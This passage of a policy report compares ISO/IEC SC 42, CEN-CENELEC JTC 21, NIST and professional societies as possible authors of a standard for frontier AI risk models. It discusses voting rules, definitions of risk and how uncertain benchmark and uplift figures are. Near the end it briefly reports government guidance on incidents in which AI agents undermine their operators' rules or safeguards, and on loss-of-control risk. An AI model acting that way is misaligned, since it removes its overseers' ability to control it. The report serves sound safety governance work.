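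Drafters can do a good deal without those data. A standard can set requirements for a sound estimate without including the numbers that go into it, as ASME's does. SaferAI, which is not an AI developer, built cyber risk models. Drafters do need to understand how test evidence can mislead, but former employees and some other people outside the companies do.

Peer review is harder to arrange. An AI equivalent of the nuclear plant visits would probably need access to test results, safeguards and records of misuse, which companies keep from competitors and, for security reasons, from the public. IEEE could write a requirement for that access, but it could not make a company grant it. The objection about data is therefore much weaker against a society writing a standard than against one acting without a regulator's support.

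Critics can also object that AI has no licensed profession. In many places, an engineer who approves an unsafe bridge can lose her licence, which gives her a reason to refuse her employer and some protection when she does. AI evaluators have no such reason or protection. However, the nuclear standard depends on having enough experienced people to review one another's work, and on those people expecting a career in the field after they leave their current employer. It does not depend on a special licence for risk analysts.

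AI still has only a small community of competent reviewers of risk models. IEEE binds participants to its code of ethics and can suspend those who hide their affiliations, but it can't create reviewers by writing rules. A trial-use standard might help, since analysts would learn to review risk models by testing the requirements on real ones. It would also show how many competent reviewers exist before the standard became final.

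Any society that tried this would have to compete for the same few specialists. In June 2026 ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited them to join a frontier AI project at INCITS, the American committee for information technology standards, which is not a professional society. James Gealy, who leads SaferAI's standards work, tested spacecraft before he turned to AI risk, which is the kind of background a joint committee would look for. According to Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models*, he edits one document for the ISO/IEC committee on AI and co-edits the European standard on AI risk management.

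## Could the ISO/IEC committee on AI write it?

In 2017, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set up a joint committee on AI called ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, which is subcommittee 42 of their joint committee on information technology. ISO describes its scope as standardisation "in the area of Artificial Intelligence", so it could take on risk models without a new mandate. SC 42's members are countries, whereas IEEE ballots individuals or organisations.

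### Countries as members

Countries join the committee through their national standards bodies, such as ANSI for the United States or BSI for the United Kingdom. Participating members must vote on every formal question and contribute to meetings, while observers may comment and attend. Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, counted 45 participating members and 25 observers, up from the 31 and 16 ISO listed in December 2020.

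Each country's mirror committee settles its position and vote. A British biosecurity researcher who thought a draft ignored her field would take the point to BSI's mirror committee, which would decide whether to adopt it as the British view. Under ISO/IEC's procedures (2026), a national body must take account of "all relevant interests" in its country, but it decides how. The international votes have no equivalent of ANSI's one-third cap on each interest group.

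### From proposal to publication

A new edition of these procedures replaced the separate rules for the joint committee. ISO (2026) scheduled the new edition to take effect on 5 October 2026. A standard normally passes through five stages before publication.

| Stage | Who works on the text | What it takes to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The proposer, who supplies a draft or an outline | Two-thirds of participating members voting, and experts from at least five of those in favour |
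| Preparatory | A working group | Consensus in the group |
| Committee | The working group, using countries' comments | Consensus among participating members, as judged by the chair |
| Enquiry | The working group, using comments from all national bodies | Two-thirds of participating members voting in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | Nobody, except to correct errors | The same two thresholds |

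Participating countries appoint the working group's experts, who act in a personal capacity, as members do under IEEE's individual method. Consensus means general agreement without sustained opposition from any important part of the interests concerned. The committee's leaders must try to resolve such opposition. If they fail, they can still go ahead, and the objectors can appeal.

At the enquiry and approval stages, even national bodies outside the committee can vote. If only the 45 participating members vote on an enquiry draft, 12 votes against defeat it, because 12 is more than a quarter of 45, although the 33 in favour are well over two-thirds. If 15 other countries also vote in favour, opponents need 16 of the 60 votes. Countries that took no part in the drafting can also block a text, since a draft would fail if all 45 participating members approved it but 16 others voted no with technical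 reasons.

Companies have no vote, so a company that wanted to stop a draft would have to persuade mirror committees in a dozen or more countries. Critics accused Microsoft of trying to persuade that many committees to approve its OOXML document format.

The committee can also publish a Technical Specification when a subject is still developing. A Technical Specification needs a two-thirds vote of participating members, may contain requirements, and can coexist with a competing specification that takes a different approach. For AI risk models, it would serve much the same purpose as the nuclear societies' trial-use standards. The committee can also take a shortcut and adopt a document that an outside organisation has already published.

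Outside organisations can join as liaisons if two-thirds of the participating members who vote approve. ISO's list of full liaisons includes IEEE, Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier AI developers, is not on the list. Liaisons can see the documents, attend meetings, nominate experts and propose new projects, but they cannot vote. A group of professional societies could therefore write an outline and have IEEE submit it.

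### The people who would write it

More than 250 experts from over 35 national bodies were due at SC 42's April 2026 meeting, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026). The committee is strongest on software quality, testing and governance. *Opening Plenary Report* (Filip, 2024), by the convenor of its trustworthiness group, lists projects on reliability, a quality model for AI systems, nudging, and a template for documenting ethical implications.

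SC 42 has some access to quantitative risk analysts. In April 2023, it approved a joint working group with the IEC subcommittee responsible for the main standard on functional safety, a field whose engineers estimate how often protective systems fail (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). SC 42 also exchanges documents with the ISO committee that wrote ISO 31000. The IEC's dependability committee, which wrote the standard on fault trees (diagrams that trace a failure back to combinations of causes), can read SC 42's documents, but ISO doesn't list SC 42 as having access to that committee's documents.

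Frontier AI evaluators are harder to find on the committee. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that several advanced AI companies, including OpenAI, were largely absent. Roberts and Ziosi also thought the committee's relations with government AI safety institutes appeared weak. They explain the companies' absence by comparing AI with the internet, whose products could not connect without shared standards. An AI model works without a risk standard, so its developer has less reason to spend time on one.

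SC 42 can draw on the threat knowledge of its sister committee for information security, which would help with the ransomware example. None of the outside organisations on ISO's liaison list specialises in biological weapons, so national bodies would have to find experts in that field themselves.

### What its risk standards require

SC 42's guidance on risk management, ISO/IEC 23894, applies the general framework of ISO 31000 to AI. According to Ziosi and colleagues, it recommends that an organisation setting its risk criteria consider how to define and measure consequences and likelihood, determine the level of risk, keep measurements consistent, and account for several risks in combination. Analysts A and B could each do all of this and still disagree about how many attacks take place.

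ISO 31000's clause on the quality of information doesn't settle the matter either. Under it, analysts should use the best available information, add to it where necessary and consider the limits of their knowledge. A could argue that police reports are the best available information, and B could argue that this is true only after a correction for unreported attacks. The framework prescribes no technique for the analysis.

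ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which an organisation controls its work on AI. It comes closer to a test of quality, because it requires a risk-assessment process that would give consistent, valid and comparable results when repeated. But this requirement compares an organisation's results with its own earlier ones. If A and B each repeated their own method every year, A could get about $10 million each time while B got about $1 billion.

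ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on assessing how an AI system could affect individuals and society. Reading it might lead A to consider the customers she left out, who suffer when a firm has to close for weeks, but it has no method for estimating their losses.

These documents also inherit a definition of risk from ISO 31000 that fits frontier AI badly. ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", meaning the organisation's objectives. ISO 14971, the standard for medical devices, defines it as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A risk model for frontier AI needs the second definition, since most of the people the model covers are outside the company. SC 42 could adopt it for a new standard, but would then have to explain how that definition fits with ISO/IEC 23894.

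### Work on general-purpose AI

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 has begun to write about newer AI systems. A 2024 meeting schedule included a study item on guidance for generative AI, and by 2025 the committee was updating its basic vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, to cover advanced AI.

The most relevant project is ISO/IEC 42119-8, which Singapore proposed in April 2026. InDiplomacy (2026) describes its focus as benchmarking and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. According to IDM, the project aims to make results easier to reproduce and to compare between organisations and countries. This would help with one input to a risk model. A and B could start from the same trustworthy test score, but they would still have to decide how much the capability it measures raises an attacker's chance of success.

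A project on risk models could still follow. In May 2026 the parent committee began surveying national bodies and its own groups about future standards work (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026). Any national body can also propose a project directly, so the American frontier AI project at INCITS could eventually reach SC 42 through ANSI.

### Company frameworks and ISO standards compared

The October 2025 comparison by Ziosi and colleagues, from the University of Oxford and other institutions, describes in the most detail what such a project would have to add. Its 23 signatories include people from SaferAI, the AI Standards Hub, MLCommons and Canada's national body, the Standards Council of Canada. None lists a post at the five companies whose safety frameworks the study examines, so it relies on what those companies have published and acknowledges that they may do more internally.

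The two sets of documents agree in outline. Both make senior people responsible for risk, call for comparing assessment results with criteria set beforehand and choosing safeguards accordingly, and provide for outside consultation and later revision. Like ISO 31000, Meta's and Microsoft's frameworks also cover the risk that remains after safeguards.

The standards fall short on several points specific to frontier AI:

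- They start from a system's intended purpose and setting, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose.
- They rarely include a cheap early check that triggers deeper testing. Microsoft looks for leading indicators of dangerous capabilities and tests further if it finds them. The general ISO/IEC guide to writing safety standards has detailed instructions on risk analysis but no such step.
- Neither ISO 31000 nor ISO/IEC 23894 explicitly covers the reporting of serious incidents, and outside stress-testing rarely features in standards of this kind.
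- Safeguards such as misuse filters and staged release are largely missing.

A standard for risk models would also have to fill a gap left by both ISO and the companies. ISO's approach expects an analysis to end in a judgement about likelihood and severity, but lets the analyst choose the method. The companies mainly test their models. They leave the judgement about likelihood and severity implicit, and don't usually explain how they combine results from several methods. Other industries set numerical limits. In aviation, for example, failures that would prevent a safe landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Ziosi and colleagues want future standards for frontier AI to link thresholds to severity and likelihood, and to require companies to justify their choice between numbers and categories.

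### Would SC 42 be a good choice?

SC 42 has much of what a professional society would have to build, including a mandate, working procedures and members on every inhabited continent. Trade law also encourages governments to base their rules on international standards, such as those SC 42 writes. Auditors already certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, and SC 42 has written ISO/IEC 42006 for the bodies that issue the certificates. An auditor who checks that a company has a risk-assessment process could also check whether its risk models follow a standard.

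That advantage is smaller than it looks. Auditors of management systems examine policies and records, and most could not judge whether the two steps in B's model are independent. The nuclear standard relies on experienced analysts to make that judgment. Uptake is also modest so far. Roberts and Ziosi cite Anthropic among the early users of ISO/IEC 42001, but their interviewees described low adoption of international AI standards.

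Roberts and Ziosi go further and argue that ISO, IEC and similar bodies should not "standardise the frontier" at all. They think these bodies do best with process and management standards for well-established problems, and should partner with faster organisations, such as industry consortia and AI safety institutes, and leave detailed technical specifications to them. Consensus takes time, and there may be none on new subjects. Some of their interviewees added that efforts to widen participation had slowed the work, because newcomers reopened questions that the group had nearly settled.

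Their evidence comes from 50 interviews and a case study of fairness in language models, and they don't claim the case study represents every subject. Fairness is an especially hard case because countries disagree about what it means. One interviewee said a standard built on an American rule of thumb for detecting discrimination would be illegal to apply in Britain. Risk modelling also raises questions of value, such as which harms to count, but national law doesn't affect whether two steps in an attack are independent.

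The division of labour that Roberts and Ziosi propose would suit risk models fairly well. Other industries have for decades required modellers to state the baseline, record expert judgements and test how much the result depends on each input, and these requirements change slowly. The interpretation of test scores changes much faster. SC 42 could write the slow-changing requirements and refer to specifications from other bodies for the rest.

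The committee's best-known documents are management standards, but it has also worked on methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks, using both statistics and mathematical proof, and for measuring the performance of systems that sort data into categories. Its members can therefore agree on technical methods. However, those methods measure how a system behaves and do not follow a chain of events through to the harm.

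The shortage of frontier specialists is harder to fix. The rules let national bodies appoint anyone they choose, and a government could ask them to appoint staff from its AI safety institute. A working group's convenor can also invite a guest to up to two meetings. But one of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process, so specialists who joined when the project started might spend much of the drafting period learning how to take part. AI companies would have more reason to lend their staff for that long if a regulator had promised to accept the finished standard, as the NRC did for nuclear operators.

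## Could the European standards committee on AI write it?

CEN and CENELEC, the standards organisations whose members are the national bodies of 34 countries, set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) in June 2021 to write AI standards. A company that follows a JTC 21 standard approved by the European Commission gains legal protection under the EU's AI Act. So far this applies only to high-risk AI systems, meaning products that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, such as AI in medical devices or schools. It doesn't yet apply to the general-purpose models that are the subject of frontier risk models.

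JTC 21 works much like SC 42, with national bodies sending the experts and casting the votes. Denmark's standards body runs the secretariat, and one working group handles risk management. Adam Leon Smith, who edits the committee's quality-management standard, writes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that countries have 12 weeks to vote and comment on a draft during the public enquiry, and that 17 partner organisations may also comment. CEN and CENELEC members must then adopt the finished standard unchanged, so it also becomes a national standard in Britain, Switzerland and Türkiye.

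### How a standard gains legal force

The process starts with a request from the European Commission, which made its first request on AI in May 2023 and replaced it after the AI Act had passed. The new request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), covers ten areas of standards for high-risk systems, including risk management, data, human oversight and cybersecurity. Each standard must include an annex that matches its clauses to the requirements of the Act.

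Once CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the European Commission reviews its substance. If the standard reflects the law accurately, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, which creates a presumption of conformity. For example, a company that sells software for marking school exams must show that its product meets the Act's requirements, one of which is a risk-management system. If the company follows the cited standard, authorities must presume that the product complies on every point the standard covers. The Commission explains that the burden of proof then falls on the authorities. A company that uses its own method can still comply, but it has to show that its product meets each requirement.

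The Commission can cite part of a standard and leave out the rest, much as the NRC endorses the nuclear standard with exceptions. EU officials also attend JTC 21's meetings as counsellors and point out problems early, although they don't write the text.

### Why JTC 21 worked apart from ISO/IEC

JTC 21 prefers to build on ISO/IEC standards because this saves time and keeps European and international texts aligned. In August 2024, ISO/IEC was leading joint work on logging and on tests of language systems, according to a JTC 21 project list annexed to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). But JTC 21 declined to develop its risk-management and trustworthiness standards jointly, which the newsletter attributes to "the specificities of the European context".

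The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's own scientists, explains that ISO/IEC's work on AI risk starts from the organisation's own objectives, whereas the Act protects individuals. It adds that the international documents concentrate on how organisations behave, while the Act regulates products. A document that contains only guidance, such as ISO/IEC 23894, also can't create a presumption of conformity. In its 2025 request, the Commission made it a rule that European standards should not be based on international ones unless these are compatible with the Act's definitions and objectives.

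JTC 21 has therefore already settled the definition of risk, which SC 42 would have to reopen for frontier AI. The drawback is a second risk standard for companies that sell both inside and outside Europe.

### What the draft risk standard asks for

JTC 21 began its risk-management standard in April 2024 and sent a draft, prEN 18228, out for comment in May 2026. The contents list, scope and many of the definitions in CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) are free to read, but the full text must be bought. The German edition, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), costs at least €173.40.

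The draft gives risk two components, the probability of harm and its severity. It expressly excludes risks to organisations themselves. It takes some of its vocabulary from medical device standards, and describes a sequence that runs from a hazard to a risk scenario, then to a hazardous situation, and finally to a harm. An analyst who has worked on nuclear PRA would recognise that sequence.

Under the draft, a provider identifies the hazards, estimates the risks, compares them with criteria it set in advance, and reduces the risks where necessary. It keeps the records in a risk management file, which a third analyst could check. The criteria must be objective, but the draft sets no acceptable level of risk, so the company in the ransomware example could keep its limit of $100 million or argue for a higher one.

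The committee might not be able to express the limit in dollars. The draft counts damage to property, data or infrastructure only when it can affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Ransomware that shut down a hospital would clearly qualify. The ransoms, repairs and lost trade that analysts A and B added up would qualify only if the company could trace them to such an effect.

The draft covers deliberate misuse, which is an advantage over the nuclear standard, which excludes sabotage. Providers must consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and a note to the definition specifies that this can be intentional. A and B would both have to consider criminals who use the model to break into networks.

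Judging by the contents list, estimation seems to be a small part of the document. The clause on it takes up about two pages, compared with about four for the criteria of acceptable risk. No heading mentions uncertainty, expert judgement or outside review of the estimate, though individual clauses may touch on them. According to the introduction, other standards or regulations can require specific methods for particular systems, so a standard for risk models could fit under this one.

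The definition of risk doesn't exclude rare and very large harms, but the surrounding process suits products better. If the exam software wrongly fails 80 pupils in a test on 20,000 old papers, or 0.4%, its maker can predict about 800 wrong fails in 200,000 papers and check that prediction against pupils' appeals. No frontier AI company can check a catastrophe estimate this way. To show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that its model causes a catastrophe less than once in 10,000 years, it would need about 30,000 years without one. It would have to build up the probability step by step instead.

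Like the ISO standards, the draft ties the analysis to a system's intended purpose, which the developer of a general-purpose model can't specify precisely. Pouget and Zuhdi (2024), in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, considered AI standards immature compared with those in similar industries, and treated general-purpose systems as posing separate difficulties.

The Act also treats high-risk systems and general-purpose models separately. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) matches the draft standard prEN 18228 to Article 9, which covers risk management for high-risk systems. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) leaves general-purpose models out of its analysis because the Act sets a different risk-management process for them. The draft would still apply to a high-risk product built on a frontier model, such as exam software, but only to the risks of that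 product.

### No request for general-purpose models

The Commission could also ask JTC 21 for a standard covering the duties of companies that supply general-purpose models. Article 40 of the AI Act allows such a request (European Union, 2024), and a standard written in response could create the same presumption of conformity. The Commission must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit, and other interested parties.

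The Commission appears not to have requested a standard covering the duties for general-purpose models. The Joint Research Centre confirms that the 2023 request left out these duties, and the 2025 request kept the same scope. AI is the first priority in the Commission's standards programme for 2026, but CEN-CENELEC's *CEN and CENELEC Welcome the European Commission’s Annual Union Work Programme 2026* (2026) mentions no work on general-purpose models. The current request expires on 28 February 2027, which might give the Commission a chance to widen the scope. If it did, JTC 21 would take on the work while still finishing its overdue standards for high-risk systems.

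### The Code of Practice

In the meantime, companies can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* describes the code as an interim measure until European standards for these models exist. Signing is voluntary, and companies may show compliance in other ways.

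The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, began work on the code with a public consultation that closed on 18 September 2024. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. Three working groups prepared the safety chapter, chaired by Matthias Samwald, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. The groups had six vice-chairs, including Marta Ziosi, who led the comparison of company safety frameworks with ISO standards. The groups published successive drafts, and participants could comment on the third through a survey until 30 March 2025. The final code came out on 10 July 2025, nine months after the chairs and vice-chairs were appointed, according to their statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. The Commission and the AI Board then accepted the code as an adequate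 way to show compliance.

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies to the most advanced models, those that pose "systemic" risks. For each such risk, a signatory must write scenarios of how the harm could happen and gather evidence from outside the model, such as past incidents and forecasts. It must also test the model, model the risk, estimate it, and keep monitoring after release. The estimate should cover the likelihood and severity of the harm, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

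Signatories also define their own tiers of risk, explain why they chose them and decide which tiers are acceptable. They forecast when one of their models will pass the highest tier reached so far, and must state the assumptions and uncertainties behind the forecast. They complete a full assessment before they put a model on the market and give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their safety framework.

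On paper, the code already obliges companies to build risk models, but its requirement for "state of the art" work doesn't specify which data or assumptions to use. One signatory could submit A's estimate of $10 million and another could submit B's of $1 billion. An official who compared them would notice the hundredfold gap, but would have no agreed document listing the choices each company had to justify.

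This problem is now real, because the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on 2 August 2026. In October, Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that the Commission was reviewing answers from more than 30 companies about their safety and security measures. A scientific panel of 60 experts advises the Commission. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Europe therefore has a regulator that could use a standard on risk models, as the United States did when the NRC turned to ASME.

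### Appointed experts or a committee?

The code took nine months to write, while JTC 21 needed about two years to get its risk-management standard as far as a public draft. Part of the reason is that a list of commitments is easier to write than requirements an auditor can check. The method also helped, because the Commission could choose people for what they knew and the chairs could decide between conflicting comments without a vote. A committee has to work with the experts that national bodies send. JTC 21's secretariat noted in slides for member states, *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the EU, 2025), that many of the committee's experts were new to drafting standards. The committee does have some frontier expertise, since James Gealy of SaferAI co-edits the risk-management standard. The Commission can also pay specialists to take part, and has already supported more than 900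 experts through its StandICT.eu programme.

Appointed experts can also write about methods that are still changing. JTC 21's draft defines the state of the art as what people in the field generally accept as good practice, which need not include experimental research. Much of AI risk modelling is experimental, so under that definition a company could argue that it had to do very little. Samwald and colleagues recognised that the best methods are still developing and wrote in the chapter's recitals that signatories should help advance them.

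The code's main disadvantage is that it has less authority than a European standard. Someone who disagreed with the third draft could fill in the survey but had no vote and none of the protections that American rules give objectors, such as a written answer and a right of appeal. Under its own terms, following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and only a cited European standard brings the presumption of conformity. A company with a sound risk model therefore has weaker protection under the code than the maker of the exam software would have under prEN 18228. A company that disliked a requirement could also call it the opinion of nine people the Commission had picked, which would be harder to say of a text that most of Europe's national bodies had approved.

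A committee can be less transparent than the chairs were. The chairs published their drafts, whereas JTC 21's draft is mostly behind a paywall. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has questioned the Commission about the secrecy of the committee's minutes and list of participants. The Commission replied that data protection and copyright prevent it from releasing the minutes. A committee is also subject to government influence, since the Commission decides whether its result is good enough, as it does for the chairs.

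The two methods can also be combined. ASME had a small team of experts write the nuclear standard and a separate, balanced committee vote on it. In Europe, appointed specialists could draft the requirements for risk models, and JTC 21 could put them through enquiry and a vote. The code's recitals leave an opening for such a document by accepting that signatories "may be able to rely on international standards" that cover its provisions, but it's unclear whether a purely European or American standard would count.

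In October 2026 the Commission proposed rules that would let other standards bodies contribute when a need is urgent or highly specialised, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. That might let a professional society draft a standard on risk models for European use. The proposal also clarifies when the Commission can fall back on "common specifications", technical rules for cases where no full standard is ready. It still needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member states.

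## Could NIST and an American standards committee write it?

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, could draft the standard, and an American committee called INCITS could vote on it. NIST can't produce a consensus standard alone because it doesn't hold consensus votes. It holds workshops, publishes drafts and collects comments, but its own staff decide the final wording.

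American policy encourages this split. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, which pushed the NRC towards professional societies, directs federal agencies to prefer private consensus standards to their own and assigns NIST to coordinate the effort. A 2026 NIST report calls the American approach to AI standards "private sector-led" and lists risk-based management of AI systems among the subjects that urgently need standards.

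### The AI Risk Management Framework

In January 2023, NIST published its best-known AI document, the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which Congress had requested. The framework took about 18 months of workshops and drafts. It sorts an organisation's work on AI risk into four functions: govern (assign responsibility), map (identify the risks in context), measure (analyse and track them) and manage (act on them).

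NIST's AI Risk Management Framework defines risk as a combination of an event's likelihood and the size of its consequences, which suits frontier AI better than the definition in ISO 31000. But under the framework, organisations choose their own methods and decide how much risk they will tolerate. Two analysts could both map the same ransomware threat, measure it in different ways and report figures that differ by a factor of 100.

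Companies have grown used to the framework. In early 2026 NIST asked how to secure AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The replies favoured adding "profiles" to existing NIST documents over creating a new framework, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). A profile applies the framework to one subject. NIST issued one for generative AI in 2024, and its *Super intelligence* page lists a concept note for another on critical infrastructure. A profile on risk models is probably the document NIST could produce fastest, since no outside body would have to approve it, but that would also make it a government guideline rather than a consensus standard.

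### Zero drafts

The zero drafts project brings NIST closer to writing a standard. A zero draft is a detailed first text that NIST writes from public suggestions and then hands to a standards developer. NIST started the pilot in March 2025 because people kept asking for faster standards and for contributions from experts who don't normally sit on standards committees, two goals that are hard to combine.

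NIST first asks the public which subjects matter most and publishes a concept paper or outline for each one it selects. It turns the responses into a draft, revises the draft after further comments, and submits the result to a standards developer as a proposal for a new project. Jesse Dunietz, who leads the NIST project, describes it in *AI Standards Zero Drafts* as a "pre-standardization effort" meant to feed into formal standards. Anyone can read the drafts for free and comment by email, whereas IEEE and the European committee charge for theirs.

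The pilot covers two of the four subjects that NIST originally offered: public documentation for AI models and datasets, and testing. NIST released a draft on documentation in July 2026, sixteen months after the project began, and took comments until 16 September. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) describes it as the pilot's first document. On testing, NIST had published only an outline by 30 July 2026. Neither text had gone to a standards developer by then, so nobody yet knows whether a zero draft shortens the committee's work.

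The testing text matters more for risk models. NIST's 2025 outline covers "testing, evaluation, verification and validation" (TEVV), the work of finding out whether an AI system does what it should. The planned standard would give organisations a general way to set their test objectives and recognise the limits of their methods, but it would not focus on specific methods. Analysts A and B would have to be clear about what their tests were meant to establish, but they could still disagree over whether a good score raises an attacker's chance of success by a quarter or by half.

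The companies' association, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), asked NIST to add separate guidance for advanced general-purpose models in an appendix that would draw partly on the Forum's own reports. Two of its comments touch on risk modelling. It asked for guidance on "marginal risk", the extra risk that a model adds compared with tools people already have, which the formula in the ransomware example calculates. It also agreed with NIST that large AI models are hard to break into components that testers can evaluate separately.

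That observation is a problem for anyone who wants to copy the nuclear method, since a PRA works by breaking a plant into pumps, valves and pipes. It is less of a problem for misuse, where analysts can divide the attack into steps without breaking down the model. For loss of control, the chain of events includes the AI system's own behaviour, so analysts would find it harder to identify steps they could assign separate probabilities to.

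NIST could write a zero draft on risk models, because it accepts suggestions for future subjects. It looks for topics that are backed by a body of scientific work, are mature enough to standardise, and don't overlap with existing projects. AI risk modelling would have trouble meeting the maturity criterion if the draft prescribed a technique, but less trouble if it covered only what analysts must disclose and justify. The INCITS project on frontier AI might count as an overlap, so the proposal would have to be clearly narrower.

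### NIST's AI centre

NIST's specialists in frontier AI work in a centre that the Biden administration set up as the AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to the trade news site ExecutiveGov. A recent executive order had told agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence", and SI means AI in the centre's recent documents.

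The centre is the only candidate outside the companies with regular access to unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*, a press release from May 2026, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weakened or removed safeguards so that evaluators can see what a model can do when unrestricted. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

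The centre is also working on the confidentiality problem that would hamper peer review of AI risk models. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the centre began a project with the nonprofit OpenMined in March 2026 on ways to evaluate AI systems without exposing confidential data. If the methods work, an outside reviewer might be able to check a company's test results without taking a copy of them.

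Outsiders can contribute through NIST's AI consortium. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that the AI Safety Institute Consortium grew from about 200 organisations to about 280, but that NIST published no records of its meetings, goals or achievements. In May 2026 NIST dropped "safety" from the consortium's name and invited new members. NIST said it would admit organisations with relevant technical skills on a first-come, first-served basis. ANSI's balance rule would not allow a voting group to form that way, but the consortium only advises NIST and has no standard to vote on.

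Several of the consortium's task groups could help with risk models. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* lists six, including groups on the testing zero draft, evaluation methods, and chemical and biological security. NIST later added Task Group 8, on the capabilities, monitoring and containment of AI agents.

### What the centre has written about measurement

The centre's guidance has moved closer to the inputs of a risk model. It began with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or exercises. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced AI 800-2, a draft on how to design and run such tests, with comments open until 31 March 2026.

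In February 2026 NIST also published AI 800-3, on the statistics of benchmark results. *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* (Jamison, 2026) explains its main distinction, between a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark and its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. If a model solves 30 of the 40 exercises in Cybench, its accuracy on those exercises is 75%. If they are a random sample from a much larger set, its accuracy on that set could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to nearly 90%. An analyst who puts 75% into a risk model as if it were exact ignores that range.

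NIST published the most relevant document so far, the draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SP 2400-801), on 24 November 2026 and invited comments until 22 February. Researchers often measure uplift by giving one group an AI system and another group ordinary tools. If 5 of 50 novices complete a hacking task without AI and 10 of 50 complete it with AI, the success rate has doubled, but groups this small can differ by luck. These results are consistent with anything from a slight fall in the success rate to a rise of about 24 percentage points.

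In the ransomware example, A and B disagreed about uplift by a factor of five, so shared practices for measuring it could bring their estimates closer. They would still have to agree on the number of attacks and the damage from each. If B accepted A's figure for uplift and kept everything else, B's estimate would fall from $1 billion to $200 million, still twenty times A's. Uplift in a test is also only a proxy for uplift in a real attack, where the victim has defences and the attacker has more time.

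The centre's other recent work concerns loss of control. On 16 October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training or evaluation of AI agents. They cover cases in which an agent, without instruction, undermines its operator's rules or safeguards. According to the National Law Review, companies should carry out a structured risk assessment before a training run and begin only when their leaders are satisfied with the risk. The agencies did not prescribe a method for that assessment, so a standard on risk models could supply one.

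Companies should also voluntarily report incidents and near-misses to CAISSI and the NSA. These reports could be more useful to risk analysts than the rest of the document. Loss of control has no comparable past catastrophes to count, but near-misses might become frequent enough to count, and nuclear analysts have long used them to estimate the chance of accidents that haven't happened. The reports will support such estimates only if most companies submit them and also disclose how many hours their agents ran, since ten near-misses in a thousand hours imply a much higher risk than ten in a million.

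NIST wrote these practices quickly. It held a workshop on AI incidents in May, and more than 400 people from government, industry, universities, standards bodies and civil society attended, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The practices followed five months later, after Task Group 8 had commented on them. They are voluntary advice, which is easier to agree on than requirements an auditor can check.

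### What Executive Order 14409 asks of NIST

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gives NIST a small role. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. They must consult several officials, including NIST's director, but the order does not mention the AI centre.

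The process sets a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models meet it, after consulting a list of officials that does not include NIST's director. Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this section to create a compulsory licence for new models.

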